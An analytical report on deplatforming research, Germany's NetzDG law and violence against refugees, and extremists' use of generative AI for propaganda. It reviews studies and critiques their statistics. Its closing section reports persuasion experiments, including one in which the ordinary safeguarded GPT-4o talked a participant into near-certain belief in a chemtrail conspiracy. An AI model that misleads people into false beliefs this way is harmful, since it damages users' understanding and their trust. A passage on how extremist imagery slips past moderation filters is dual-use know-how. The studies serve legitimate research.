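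Compared with people who had been about as hateful on Gab beforehand, suspended users showed no clear change in the first two days. The estimated increase was largest over the first two weeks, at 0.48 on her ten-point index, and was 0.30 over the full 90 days. Since the 90-day figure includes the first two weeks, the effect in the later weeks alone must have been below 0.30. The closest followers of the groups that Facebook removed also reacted strongly at first and less later.

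Mitts did not test why people became more hateful. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) reports another result from the book, that after their suspensions these users were significantly more likely to engage with material from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. Engaging with a militia's material is closer to being recruited than posting insults is, though most people who read a militia's posts never join one.

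Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, studied an earlier period, from 2016 to 2018. They found Gab users whose usernames matched suspended accounts on Twitter or Reddit, and trained software to judge whether both accounts belonged to the same person. They identified 3,074 people from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit this way. Most had apparently opened their Gab accounts after being suspended, including 59 per cent of the Twitter users for whom the team could establish the timing.

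Ali and colleagues say in their summary that suspended users became more toxic on Gab. This was generally true of people from Reddit, but among those from Twitter, about 60 per cent became slightly less toxic and 20 per cent became much more toxic. As on Reddit after its 2020 ban, a minority of users accounted for much of the backlash. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't know why each person had been suspended, so some accounts may have belonged to spammers.

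Their finding that people posted more often on Gab is doubtful. The average user in the sample had made 51,443 posts on Twitter, which is 14 a day even if spread over ten years. On Gab the average was 485 posts in at most 18 months, or less than one a day. A few very busy accounts may have raised the Twitter average. But the team also had to rely on public archives, because Twitter doesn't let researchers keep suspended users' tweets. The archives held about a million tweets from nearly 4,800 accounts, or roughly 200 each, so any measure of past activity based on them would be far too low.

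The loss of audience is much larger and easier to believe. The average number of followers fell 98 per cent, from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab. The typical person probably lost fewer, because some of the Twitter accounts came from a collection of verified users, who tend to have large followings. Still, the fall is close to the 99 per cent that Britain First lost when it moved from Facebook to Gab.

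### Common rules and their critics

If groups exploit differences between platforms, the platforms can respond by adopting similar rules, so that a banned group has fewer lenient places to go. Mitts calls this convergence, and finds that when platforms converge on stricter rules, extremist organisations struggle to keep official accounts and their material then spreads through unofficial ones. Convergence also matters for AI, since a user whom one provider refuses can try another.

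This is a real gain, because supporters use an official account to find the group and to check which statements are genuine. But supporters' own accounts are harder to identify, and there are more of them. Islamic State supporters kept posting links to its propaganda on Twitter long after its official outlets had gone.

The main body for this kind of cooperation is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter founded in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so a small company can recognise a file that a larger one has already found. Stabile worries that the forum depends on the goodwill of a few big companies, several of which have cut their safety staff. X, formerly Twitter, reportedly left the forum's board in late 2024.

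Smaller platforms sometimes act without being members. In late 2022 the messaging app TamTam removed more than a dozen channels linked to Terrorgram, a white supremacist network whose users were leaving Telegram to avoid removals there. Stabile treats this as an exception that deserves more study. The removals show that a small platform can become stricter, and that close monitoring or public pressure may prompt it to.

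The best evidence on convergence comes from Google's app store. In July 2022 Google announced that apms must have robust systems for removing violent threats and certain kinds of misinformation. The rule affected Gettr and Truth Social, two social networks popular on the American right, but not Gab, which was not in the store. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, analysed 28 million posts by 62,000 users of the three networks. He compared how users who had written many threats and users who had written few changed after the rule, then compared that difference on Gettr and Truth Social with the difference on Gab.

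Threatening posts fell sharply on the two affected networks. Users who had been one standard deviation more threatening than average before the rule reduced their threats by an extra 40 to 60 per cent of the pre-rule mean, and the reduction lasted through the end of the study in December 2024. McRae found no sign that people who used both Gettr and Gab moved their threats to Gab.

Parler's users had moved in large numbers, and McRae thinks visibility explains the difference. He found no press coverage of Google's rule, and nobody lost a site. Someone who loses only their threatening posts and keeps their friends and feed has little reason to leave. Other explanations are possible, since losing a whole platform differs from losing some posts in more ways than publicity. But the result suggests that shared rules don't necessarily cause displacement or backlash.

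This case also illustrates Mitts's warning that convergence can give a few companies too much power over speech. One company's change to its store rules reduced threats on the affected networks, but it also reduced claims of election fraud, opposition to vaccines and commentary on the Capitol attack. Much of that speech was legal, and people had joined these networks partly because they allowed it.

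Olaizola Rosenblat's most serious objection to the book is that Mitts measures tolerance by counting the kinds of content that a platform's written rules prohibit. A company with long rules may enforce them less strictly than one with short rules, and extremists presumably care about what happens to their accounts. In McRae's study, for example, threatening posts fell sharply, but he found no change in the wording of the networks' own policies, so a count of prohibited categories would have shown no change.

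A single score per platform also hides how differently a company treats different groups. Twitter was much stricter with the Islamic State than with other jihadists, and Telegram continued to host neo-Nazis for years after it removed Islamic State channels en masse. The relevant measure for a group choosing where to go is how quickly a platform would remove that group, and no list of general rules shows that.

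Olaizola Rosenblat also points out that X and Telegram now combine large audiences with light moderation, which undermines the idea that groups must trade one for the other. This damages Mitts's theory less than it may seem, because Mitts claims that groups prefer the best available mix, and a platform offering both would be just that. The return of Britain First's leader to X fits that prediction. But X and Telegram do undermine the expectation that larger platforms moderate more strictly. That makes convergence harder to achieve, because one large lenient platform is a better substitute than dozens of small ones.

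Finally, she asks whether uniform rules would deepen resentment among people who already distrust the authorities. The Islamic State comes closest to being banned by nearly every company, and their common enforcement greatly reduced its reach. But it had few sympathisers in mainstream politics who could portray the bans as unfair, whereas far-right movements have many. No study has yet observed the effects of most large platforms excluding a far-right movement for several years.

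## Germany's online hate law and the evidence on violence

Most researchers who study platform bans measure only what people do online. The strongest evidence on violence comes from Germany, where a law passed in 2017 made large platforms delete illegal hate speech. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) estimated how the law affected attacks on refugees. They believe nobody had previously measured the offline effects of such a policy.

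### What the law required

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them surged. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, first tried a voluntary agreement with Facebook, Google and Twitter. After several months he decided the companies were not taking users' complaints seriously enough and introduced the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). It became law in October 2017, and companies risked fines from 1 January 2018.

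The act covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, it applied only to content that was already criminal, such as incitement to hatred. Once a user reported a post, the company had 24 hours to delete it if it was obviously illegal and seven days in harder cases. Companies that systemically failed to delete illegal content could be fined up to €50 million, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019). HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024) explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has no fixed deadlines, replaced the act in February 2024.

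The evidence from NetzDG is about deleting content, because the law did not require platforms to ban anyone. Banning a whole group could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Comparing towns before and after the law

Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a record of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, which two campaign groups had compiled, mostly from police data. Over three-quarters were damage to refugee housing, and most of the rest were assaults.

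The law applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no untreated region to use as a comparison. They instead compared towns by how much hateful content residents had probably been seeing. To estimate this, they used the home towns of 34,389 people who had interacted with the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with the largest Facebook following of any German party. They counted these people per resident in each of 4,466 municipalities. If deleting hateful content prevents attacks, attacks should fall most where the AfD had the most followers per resident.

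That is what happened. The paper's summary reports that anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of AfD followers, which is about three more followers per 10,000 residents. But the figure of 1 per cent is probably far too low. The researchers transformed the number of incidents with a function called the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, so that results read as percentage changes. For numbers near zero it is almost a straight line, and most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter. An appendix repeats the analysis with the untransformed counts and finds 0.022 fewer incidents per municipality per quarter, compared with an average of 0.19 before the law:

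0.022 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 12 per cent

The margin of error runs from about 6 to 17 per cent. The estimate measures only the extra fall in hate crime in more exposed towns, so it doesn't show how much hate crime fell nationally.

For a national estimate, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of other countries whose hate crime rate had tracked Germany's before the law. Lithuania makes up 55 per cent of it. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than its synthetic version. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for 21 other countries, as if each had passed the law. Germany's fall stood out more than any of theirs, which gives a p-value of 1 in 22, or 0.045, when only falls are counted. The more usual test, which also includes unexpected rises, gives 0.227, well short of significance. The case for an effect therefore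 depends mainly on the comparison between towns.

### Other explanations for the fall

The comparison assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD followers as in towns with few. The trends were similar from early 2016 until the law took effect, when a gap opened that lasted through 2019.

Refugee arrivals had slowed in March 2016, well before the law, and leaving out the peak in attacks at the start of that year does not change the estimate. This is evidence against the explanation that attacks were subsiding anyway as the refugee crisis ended, and had further to fall in some towns than in others. The researchers also controlled for how each town voted, because a heated campaign before the federal election of September 2017 could have stirred up attacks that stopped once it was over. After the law, attacks rose in towns with many AfD voters,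 relative to other towns, and fell in towns with many AfD followers on Facebook. Few outside events would have both effects, which makes this the paper's most persuasive evidence.

The evidence that the law made online content less hateful is weaker. The researchers could not collect posts from Facebook profiles, so they used Twitter. Among the most toxic quarter of users, tweets about refugees became 19 per cent less toxic after the law. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers chose these users for their high toxicity before the law, and people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average later. AfD followers on Twitter are a better test, since the researchers did not choose them for their past tweets. Their tweets about refugees became 5 per cent less toxic, but threatening language did not decrease.

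Jiménez Durán and colleagues consider a 1 per cent fall in attacks plausible given a 5 per cent fall in toxicity. A 12 per cent fall in attacks is harder to explain. Deleting a few of the most inflammatory posts could reduce crime a lot and average toxicity only a little, but the study cannot show that this happened.

One strength of the study is that its data would still include an attack on a refugee hostel by someone who had moved to a less moderated site.

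### Fewer attacks without a change in attitudes

The law could have made people less hostile to refugees or made it harder for hostile people to organise. To test the first explanation, the researchers used a household survey that asked the same people the same questions about refugees in 2016 and 2018. Attitudes to refugees did not improve more among people who used social media at least weekly than among people who used it less often or not at all. The estimate rules out a relative improvement of more than about 0.004 on an index from 0 to 1. The sample of AfD supporters is much smaller, and an improvement of up to about 0.03 remains possible for them.

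To test whether the law disrupted coordination, the researchers read descriptions of the attacks and could establish the number of attackers in 9 per cent of cases. The estimated fall was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, which they take as evidence that it did. But group attacks were more common in these data, so an equal percentage fall in both kinds would produce a similar result. The finding about attitudes is more convincing. It also fits McCauley and Moskalenko's view that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations.

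The law may also have restricted lawful speech. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, a 2025 critique, argues that short deadlines and unclear law push companies to delete legal but controversial posts. Germany fell from third to seventeenth place on an expert index of free expression between 2016 and 2020, though Jiménez Durán and colleagues say it is unclear whether NetzDG caused the drop. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* says the government's 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge whether platforms were deleting the right posts.

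### Attacks during Facebook outages

The NetzDG study builds on earlier work by two of the same researchers. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, compared 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017 with the weekly number of posts about refugees on the AfD's Facebook page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the page.

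Facebook may not have caused the link between posts about refugees and attacks. A widely reported crime by a refugee, for instance, could prompt both angry posts and attacks, perhaps more often in towns where the party is popular. To test this, Müller and Schwarz used technical failures that cut people off from Facebook for reasons unrelated to refugees. In weeks with a major Facebook outage, a surge of posts about refugees was no longer accompanied by extra attacks in the towns that used Facebook most. The link also disappeared in towns whose internet connection had failed.

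They also measured Facebook use unrelated to politics by counting fans of the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. Towns with many Nutella fans also had more attacks when the AfD page had many posts about refugees, except during outages.

The outages are a clever test, but a small one. The paper's summary statistics imply that local internet outages affected roughly 300 municipality-weeks (one municipality for one week) out of nearly 500,000. At the average rate of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week, one would expect about two attacks in those 300 even with the internet working normally, so a few more attacks could have changed the result. Facebook's outages affected the whole country and so cover far more attacks, but they occurred in only about nine of the 111 weeks, and anything else unusual about those weeks could distort the comparison. It is also surprising that an outage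 would cancel the link for an entire week if it lasted only a few hours.

A 2018 press report on the Social Science Research Council's website described Müller and Schwarz's Facebook study as a landmark study that claimed to prove that Facebook makes communities more prone to racial violence. Müller and Schwarz argue more narrowly that social media can spread hostility that has other causes, and that this pushes some people into violence. The NetzDG study supports that argument, but not fully independently, because it uses the same source for attacks and the same measure of AfD followers as the Facebook study.

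### People who look for extremist material

Studies of individuals give more direct evidence on whether seeing extremist material makes people violent. Quillette's *How Much Real-World Extremism Does Online Hate Actually Cause?* describes a 2018 systematic review in which reviewers screened more than 5,000 studies and found only 11 with relevant evidence. They called that evidence tentative, and the studies differed too much to combine their results. People who actively sought out violent radical material seemed at higher risk of political violence than people who came across it passively.

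Selection, meaning that people look for material they already agree with, could explain both this pattern and why Wolfowicz and colleagues found larger effects in observational studies than in experiments. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 support political violence, and extremist videos have no effect on anyone. Sixty per cent of the supporters watch the videos, as do 10 per cent of everyone else.

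| | Watch the videos | Don't watch |
|---|---|---|
| Support violence | 60 | 40 |
| Don't support violence | 90 | 810 |
| Share who support violence | 40% | 4.7% |

Viewers of extremist videos could be more than eight times as likely as non-viewers to support violence even if the videos changed nobody's mind. A researcher could adjust for age, sex and politics and still find a large gap, because no survey fully captures what draws people to the videos. Surveying the same people again a year later helps, but people who are already becoming more radical may start watching more videos during that year.

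Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees the material. But they usually show ordinary volunteers a small amount of it and measure attitudes soon afterwards. No ethical experiment would show months of propaganda to the people of most interest, those on the verge of violence. The near-zero result in experiments is therefore compatible with a large effect on a few people.

A Quillette article concludes from the 2018 review that keeping extremist content off large platforms is unlikely to do much, since most of its consumers are already committed. The article is adapted from a report whose lead author, Bill Ottman, co-founded the lightly moderated social network Minds. The conclusion does not follow, because even if most consumers are already committed, some of them may have first come across the material by chance, and a ban would prevent such encounters.

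The article's stronger point is that many attackers do not radicalise online. It cites a 2013 study by RAND, an American research organisation, of 15 convicted extremists and terrorists, all of whom had been in contact with other people, in person or online. It also cites an analysis of jihadist attacks and plots in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2021, which found that more attackers had radicalised offline than online. If so, even removing all online propaganda could prevent only a minority of such attacks.

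### Why terrorist attacks are too rare to settle the question

The most direct test would be to count terrorist attacks before and after a ban. Suppose a country averages 10 attacks a year and a ban reduces this to 8, which would be an impressive result for any policy. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, the number would vary by chance from year to year. The standard model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, has a variance equal to its average.

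With *n* years of data on each side of the ban, the variance of the difference between the two yearly averages is (10 + 8) ÷ *n*. The standard error is the square root of that. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting there, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true difference of 2 attacks equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

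*n* = 2.8² × (10 + 8) ÷ (10 − 8)² = 7.84 × 18 ÷ 4 ≈ 35 years

A researcher would need about 35 years of data before the ban and 35 years after. Social media has not existed that long, and the other factors that affect terrorism would not stay constant for 70 years. The same formula gives the time needed for other cases.

| Incidents a year, before and after | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|
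| 10 and 9 | 149 |
| 10 and 8 | 35 |
| 10 and 5 | 5 |
| 2,520 and 2,016 | 0.14, or about seven weeks |

The last row uses the yearly average of anti-refugee incidents in the NetzDG data and also assumes a 20 per cent fall. The contrast with the other rows explains why economists can study hate crime in Germany but are unlikely to be able to do the same for terrorism.

These figures are optimistic. Attacks tend to come in clusters, because one cell may carry out several attacks, or one attacker may inspire others. If clustering made the variance twice the average, the 35 years would become 70. Adding a comparison country also adds that country's random variation. With a steady 10 attacks a year there, a difference-in-differences estimate would need about 75 years on each side. Combining several countries that banned a group at different times would help, but only to a degree, because attacks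 in different countries often rise and fall together.

Finding no change in the number of attacks is also almost no evidence that bans fail. A researcher with five years of data before a ban and five years after it would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a real fall from 10 attacks a year to 8.

### What filtering changed on Nextdoor

Because violence is so hard to measure, experiments on the steps that come before it can be useful. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of the 100,000 users without telling the people who had written it.

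In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments only after somebody had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, and views of offensive comments fell by 12 per cent. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent. Neither trial changed how often people visited the site or how much they wrote, and neither reduced the number of offensive posts and comments they wrote. Apart from what Nextdoor had hidden, the only clear difference was that the comments people saw in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average.

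The second trial does not appear to rule out the possibility that the first filter was too weak, although Grüning and Katsaros argue that it does. By their own figures, offensive content was so rare on Nextdoor that the average user in the second trial's control group saw 0.085 offensive posts and 0.237 offensive comments in 60 days. Filtering spared the average user about a quarter of one offensive item over that period, roughly the same amount as in the first trial's 30 days. The percentage of offensive content removed rose from 12 to 95, but the amount removed from the average person's feed did not increase. On Facebook, by comparison, the audiences of removed hate groups saw nearly half a piece less hateful content every day.

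The trials are good evidence that quietly hiding a small amount of rude content does not change how neighbours behave online. They provide little evidence about heavy consumers of extremist material, and they did not measure attitudes or violence. Secrecy may also matter, since a banned user always finds out about the ban. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which users broke the rules less often after the company deleted one of their comments and told them, but not after it hid a comment without notice.

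### How long illegal posts stay up

Deleting a post after most of its audience has seen it does little to reduce exposure. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used a public database in which EU law requires platforms to record their removals. For the 2024 entries that five platforms had classified as illegal content, they estimated that the average time between posting and removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

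The YouTube figure has little to do with extremism, because 92 per cent of its entries were copyright violations. Hate speech stayed up for an average of 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, and terrorist content stayed up for 8 days on TikTok.

Truong and colleagues estimated how these delays affect exposure by simulating about 10,000 accounts that post and reshare messages on a network based on real Twitter connections. Removing illegal content in less than nine hours on average cut exposure to it by at least 95 per cent. Removing it after an average of one day cut exposure by about 60 per cent, and longer delays led to smaller reductions. By that estimate, TikTok removes terrorist content too late to prevent much of its spread.

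The actual situation is probably better than the audit indicates. The audit excludes content removed for breaking a platform's own rules. Platforms say this is more than 99 per cent of what they remove, and they rarely go on to decide whether it is also illegal. An Islamic State video that software recognises within minutes would probably be removed under those rules, so the audit may be missing the fastest removals. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones.

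The audit makes the German result harder to explain. In 2022, platforms in Germany and Austria removed 80 per cent of illegal content within 24 hours of a report, so most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports a post. NetzDG's deadlines started only with the report and could not shorten that earlier period. If deletion comes too late to reduce exposure much, it is unclear how it could have reduced attacks. People may have written fewer hateful posts because they expected platforms to delete them, an effect the simulation does not include. The estimated effect on attacks could also be too large.

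Banning an account avoids part of this problem because, even if the platform is slow to decide, the ban stops all later posts from that account before anyone sees them.

### Exposure, hate crime and terrorism

It is well established that removals reduce exposure on the platform that makes them, provided it acts quickly, but this alone is not evidence that they reduce violence.

The claim that removals reduce hate crime is plausible but depends heavily on evidence from one country. NetzDG probably prevented some attacks on refugees, though the number is uncertain. Germany had a large and steady number of attacks, and one party's Facebook page was a central meeting place for people hostile to refugees. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, in *Moderating Without Censuring*, describe their findings as clear but say it is uncertain whether similar policies would work elsewhere. Nobody has used crime data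 to test whether banning people or groups has the same effect.

No comparable evidence exists on whether bans reduce terrorism. The NetzDG data include arson, perhaps the category closest to terrorism, and the estimated effect on it is zero. But there were only 153 cases in four years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It would also be risky to infer an effect on terrorism from the fall in other attacks. Removing angry posts may well stop someone from smashing a hostel window on impulse after reading them, but a cell that has planned a bombing for months does not depend on what its members read that night.

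## AI-made propaganda in jihadist and far-right networks

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made propaganda cheaper to produce. Islamic State supporters have used it since about 2023, and the far right uses it more widely. It is much less clear that either movement has gained followers as a result.

### News bulletins, translations and a retracted ruling

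The Islamic State's supporters took up AI before its official media offices did. The first use Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* is supporters adding AI-generated images to their posts. In August 2023, Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that advises supporters on technology and security, published tips for using ChatGPT safely.

The best-known examples are news bulletins. After the Islamic State attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter posted a video on the group's Rocket.Chat server in which an AI-generated newsreader reported the attack. In May, a supporter of Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, published similar bulletins about attacks in Afghanistan. Supporters have also generated religious chants and used chatbots to translate texts, often without saying so. Broekaert and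 Clarke think official outlets have probably used AI for images and translation too.

The newsreader did not become a regular feature. Wells notes in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) that terrorist groups still make most of their material with ordinary audio, video and image software.

In June 2025, the Khorasan branch's magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, published official guidance that called using AI *fard al-'ayn*, a personal duty of every Muslim. The publisher soon retracted that ruling as a mistake but left the rest of the article in place. Most of the advice was elementary. The magazine warned readers about privacy, cautiously recommended one chatbot, and suggested using AI to think of religiously acceptable businesses, such as a modest fashion label. It mentioned media campaigns and translation only briefly. When Broekaert and Clarke ran one passage through Pangram, a tool for detecting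 machine-written text, it classified the whole passage as AI-generated.

The magazine is a poor guide to how supporters use AI, because Islamic State supporters usually try a technology before official outlets approve it. Broekaert and Clarke therefore expect to learn more from supporters' own conversations.

### Lions, memes and songs

Extremist movements use similar image and video tools to make very different content. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Macdonald and Czerwinsky (2026) summarise their report for the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. They compared jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists including incels, and "nihilistic" networks that celebrate violence without much ideology.

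Jihadist images mostly avoided gore, which could trigger moderation software, and human faces, which Salafi Islam forbids artists to depict. Supporters instead generated lions, lion cubs, horses and masked fighters, which recall phrases and images from official Islamic State propaganda. They usually added a chant or another cue so followers would understand the meaning. Some used interior-design software to create an image of a luxurious living room with a propaganda video playing on the television. Others hid a leader's face in a landscape, as in an optical illusion.

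The extreme right used AI mainly for jokes and memes. Macdonald and Czerwinsky describe pictures of the man who murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch in 2019 riding a child's pink bicycle or ordering at a kebab shop. Other pictures showed far-right killers dancing or working as DJs, typically with the number of their victims printed on top. Some of these images drew thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Far-right users have also turned to music generators. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) discusses hateful songs made with Suno and Udio, which let people who play no instrument produce a finished track.

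Much of this material breaks no explicit rule. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026, part 2) write that moderation and AI safeguards screen for well-known names and slogans, weapons, attack planning, open incitement and obvious propaganda, none of which appear in a picture of a lion. They want AI companies to test models separately for each kind of movement, with help from specialists, and to exchange warning signs with social media platforms.

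Better tests would help with some of these images more than others. A model could learn to recognise a request for a cheerful picture of a mass murderer, even if the user describes him without naming him. But no test will show that a request for a lion comes from a jihadist, because a child might make the same request. The lion becomes propaganda when someone adds the chant and posts it to a sympathetic audience. At that point the platform can see the finished post but the AI company can't, which is a good reason for them to share information.

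Content is also hard to sort by movement. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found videos made with an animation tool called Viggle AI in which famous jihadists, such as the executioner known as Jihadi John, perform a viral dance. Faces and dancing fit badly with the religious caution that Macdonald and Czerwinsky describe. Research by ISD on what it calls "Slop Jihad" suggests this is partly because Islamic State supporters make only some of these videos, while many come from a TikTok community that admires anyone who has attacked Christians. ISD also found fake potato-chip advertisements featuring a young man who had begged for his life before Islamic State gunmen killed him.

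Counting all such videos as Islamic State propaganda would overstate the group's output. The videos can still do harm by turning murderers into celebrities, but they may not be recruiting for any organisation.

### Lost legitimacy and lost authenticity

AI-made propaganda can also damage the movement that uses it. Baele and Brace's *AI Extremism* (VOX-Pol, 2024) describes two such risks. A "legitimacy hazard" arises when someone passes off machine-written work as their own. For example, a preacher may lose authority over his followers if they discover that software wrote his rulings. "Authenticity depletion" happens when a group relies so heavily on synthetic material that it comes to seem hollow, even if it never hid its use of AI.

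Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, find it hard to distinguish a loss of legitimacy from a loss of authenticity. The two overlap but have different causes. A preacher can lose legitimacy through a single exposure, whereas a group loses authenticity gradually, as artificial posts crowd out human ones.

Both risks are greatest for movements that depend on religious authority. Baele and Brace therefore expected the Islamic State to keep people in charge of doctrine and poetry and to use AI for lesser work, such as supporters' social media posts. That is roughly what has happened. The Moscow bulletin started an argument among supporters about whether they could use tools that unbelievers had trained, and later videos blurred the newsreader's face. Some researchers attribute the retraction in *Voice of Khorasan* to mockery from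 other jihadist groups.

These risks do little to constrain the far-right memes. Nobody expects a joke about a killer on a pink bicycle to come from an authoritative source, and many people who share such jokes post anonymously. The risks also mostly don't apply to translation, because the words still come from a leader whom followers trust. A bad translation could embarrass the group, but the original would still be authentic.

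Baele and Brace also expect a group that is losing ground to accept more risk. If they are right, an organisation's current caution is a poor predictor of how it would use AI after losing its territory or its best media staff.

### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin accept that AI lets terrorists produce more propaganda, faster and at lower cost, but see little evidence that it has changed what they can achieve. They mainly argue that attention is scarce, since everyone else, including people who campaign against extremism, can also produce more material, while readers have no more time to read it. A more polished video also rarely converts anyone, because people interpret propaganda through their existing beliefs and their friends' opinions.

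Translation can increase how much of a channel's propaganda gets read even when publishing more posts would not, because it reaches interested people who couldn't read the original language. Suppose a channel has 1,000 subscribers who each read ten posts a week. If AI allows it to publish 200 posts a week instead of 20, they still read 10,000 in total. If the channel instead translates its 20 posts and gains 500 readers who also read ten each, the total rises to 15,000.

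Supporters can also replace what platforms delete by posting more, as they partly did on Telegram after the 2019 removals. AI would make it easier for them to keep filling new channels, but they would still need to find readers.

What a movement lacks therefore depends on what it is trying to do.

| Activity | Main shortage without AI | Main shortage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Fluent speakers willing to help | Ways to reach readers of the new language |
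| Magazines and news bulletins | Skilled writers, editors and designers | Regular viewers who trust the source |
| Memes | Attention | Attention |
| Songs | Musicians and recording skills | Attention |
| Filling a forum with invented members | People to write the posts | Real members who believe the others are real |
| One-to-one recruitment | Recruiters' time | Prospects who start talking and trust the chatbot |

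Baele and Brace call the use of invented members "platform boosting". Few people join a new forum that looks inactive, but if AI fills it with plausible conversation, visitors may think they have found a thriving movement. This is one way easily produced content could help a group attract an audience after a ban, though the group risks ridicule if someone notices that the members are fake.

Wells looked at how quickly extremists have taken up AI and reached a conclusion similar to that of Glazzard and his colleagues. He cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities on X between January and May 2025, in which about 2 per cent of posts contained AI-generated content. He found little evidence that extremist material had surged, that targeting had improved or that audiences were responding more strongly.

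Organised criminals adopted AI much faster than extremists, and Wells uses them to test possible reasons for the difference. Cost is an unlikely reason, since many tools are free and easy to use. Moderation is also unlikely to be stopping AI-made propaganda, since so much ordinary propaganda gets through. Age and hierarchy don't explain much either, because old, hierarchical criminal gangs have adopted AI. Wells suggests that many terrorist groups may find their existing methods good enough.

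The comparison with crime also supports the argument about attention. A fraudster profits as soon as one victim believes one message, so being able to send thousands more is valuable. A recruiter needs someone to stay interested for months and then take a serious personal risk, and making messages easier to produce helps much less with that.

The evidence for slow adoption is weaker than it first appears. The 2 per cent figure probably misses a lot of machine-written text, because readers can't reliably distinguish it from other posts. The figure also dates from early 2025, and AI tools have improved much since then. In May 2026, Glazzard and his colleagues described terrorists' use of AI as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact", but that description comes from an assessment published in July 2024. They also cite the scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadis do not appear to be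 using generative AI, whereas Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations.

Other researchers see faster change. Millar (2026) calls violent extremists "rapid and creative adopters" who can now aim recruitment at vulnerable individuals. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that cybercriminals are still well ahead of extremists but that their knowledge is spreading to them. If so, the gap Wells observed may be temporary.

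Broekaert and Clarke take a middle position. They found little evidence that AI had brought the Islamic State larger audiences or more recruits, but they warn that small gains can add up. Even if better translations attract only a handful of new supporters, one of them might carry out an attack. That is true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because no measure of audience size would detect a handful of recruits.

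They also consider it highly likely that the Islamic State will use AI for microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to very small groups. Glazzard and his colleagues think past fears about microtargeting were greatly exaggerated and say no study has shown terrorists doing it. On present evidence, "efficiency" is the better description of AI-made propaganda, and translation is the most valuable use. The argument about scarce attention is less convincing for chatbots, because someone talking to a chatbot is already giving it their attention.

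### What the persuasion experiments measured

Conversation with an AI model persuades people more than reading a message the model has written. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned people to have a conversation or read a message, and asked them to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The conversations had effects 41 to 52 per cent larger than those of the written messages. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

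AI models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved participants by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points for expert human persuaders. At a later follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human effect was no longer detectable. Another experiment in the paper compared AI with professional charity canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

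Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist ideology than most political issues are. In the first experiment of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after researchers had removed nearly all its safeguards. The model could argue people into a conspiracy theory or out of one. When it argued against a theory, 16 per cent of participants moved by 40 points or more on a 100-point scale, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

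The paper also describes a conversation in which the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, brought a hesitant participant close to certainty that aircraft trails are part of a secret plot. A corrective conversation afterwards reduced the participant's belief to below its starting level, but a propagandist would not provide that correction.

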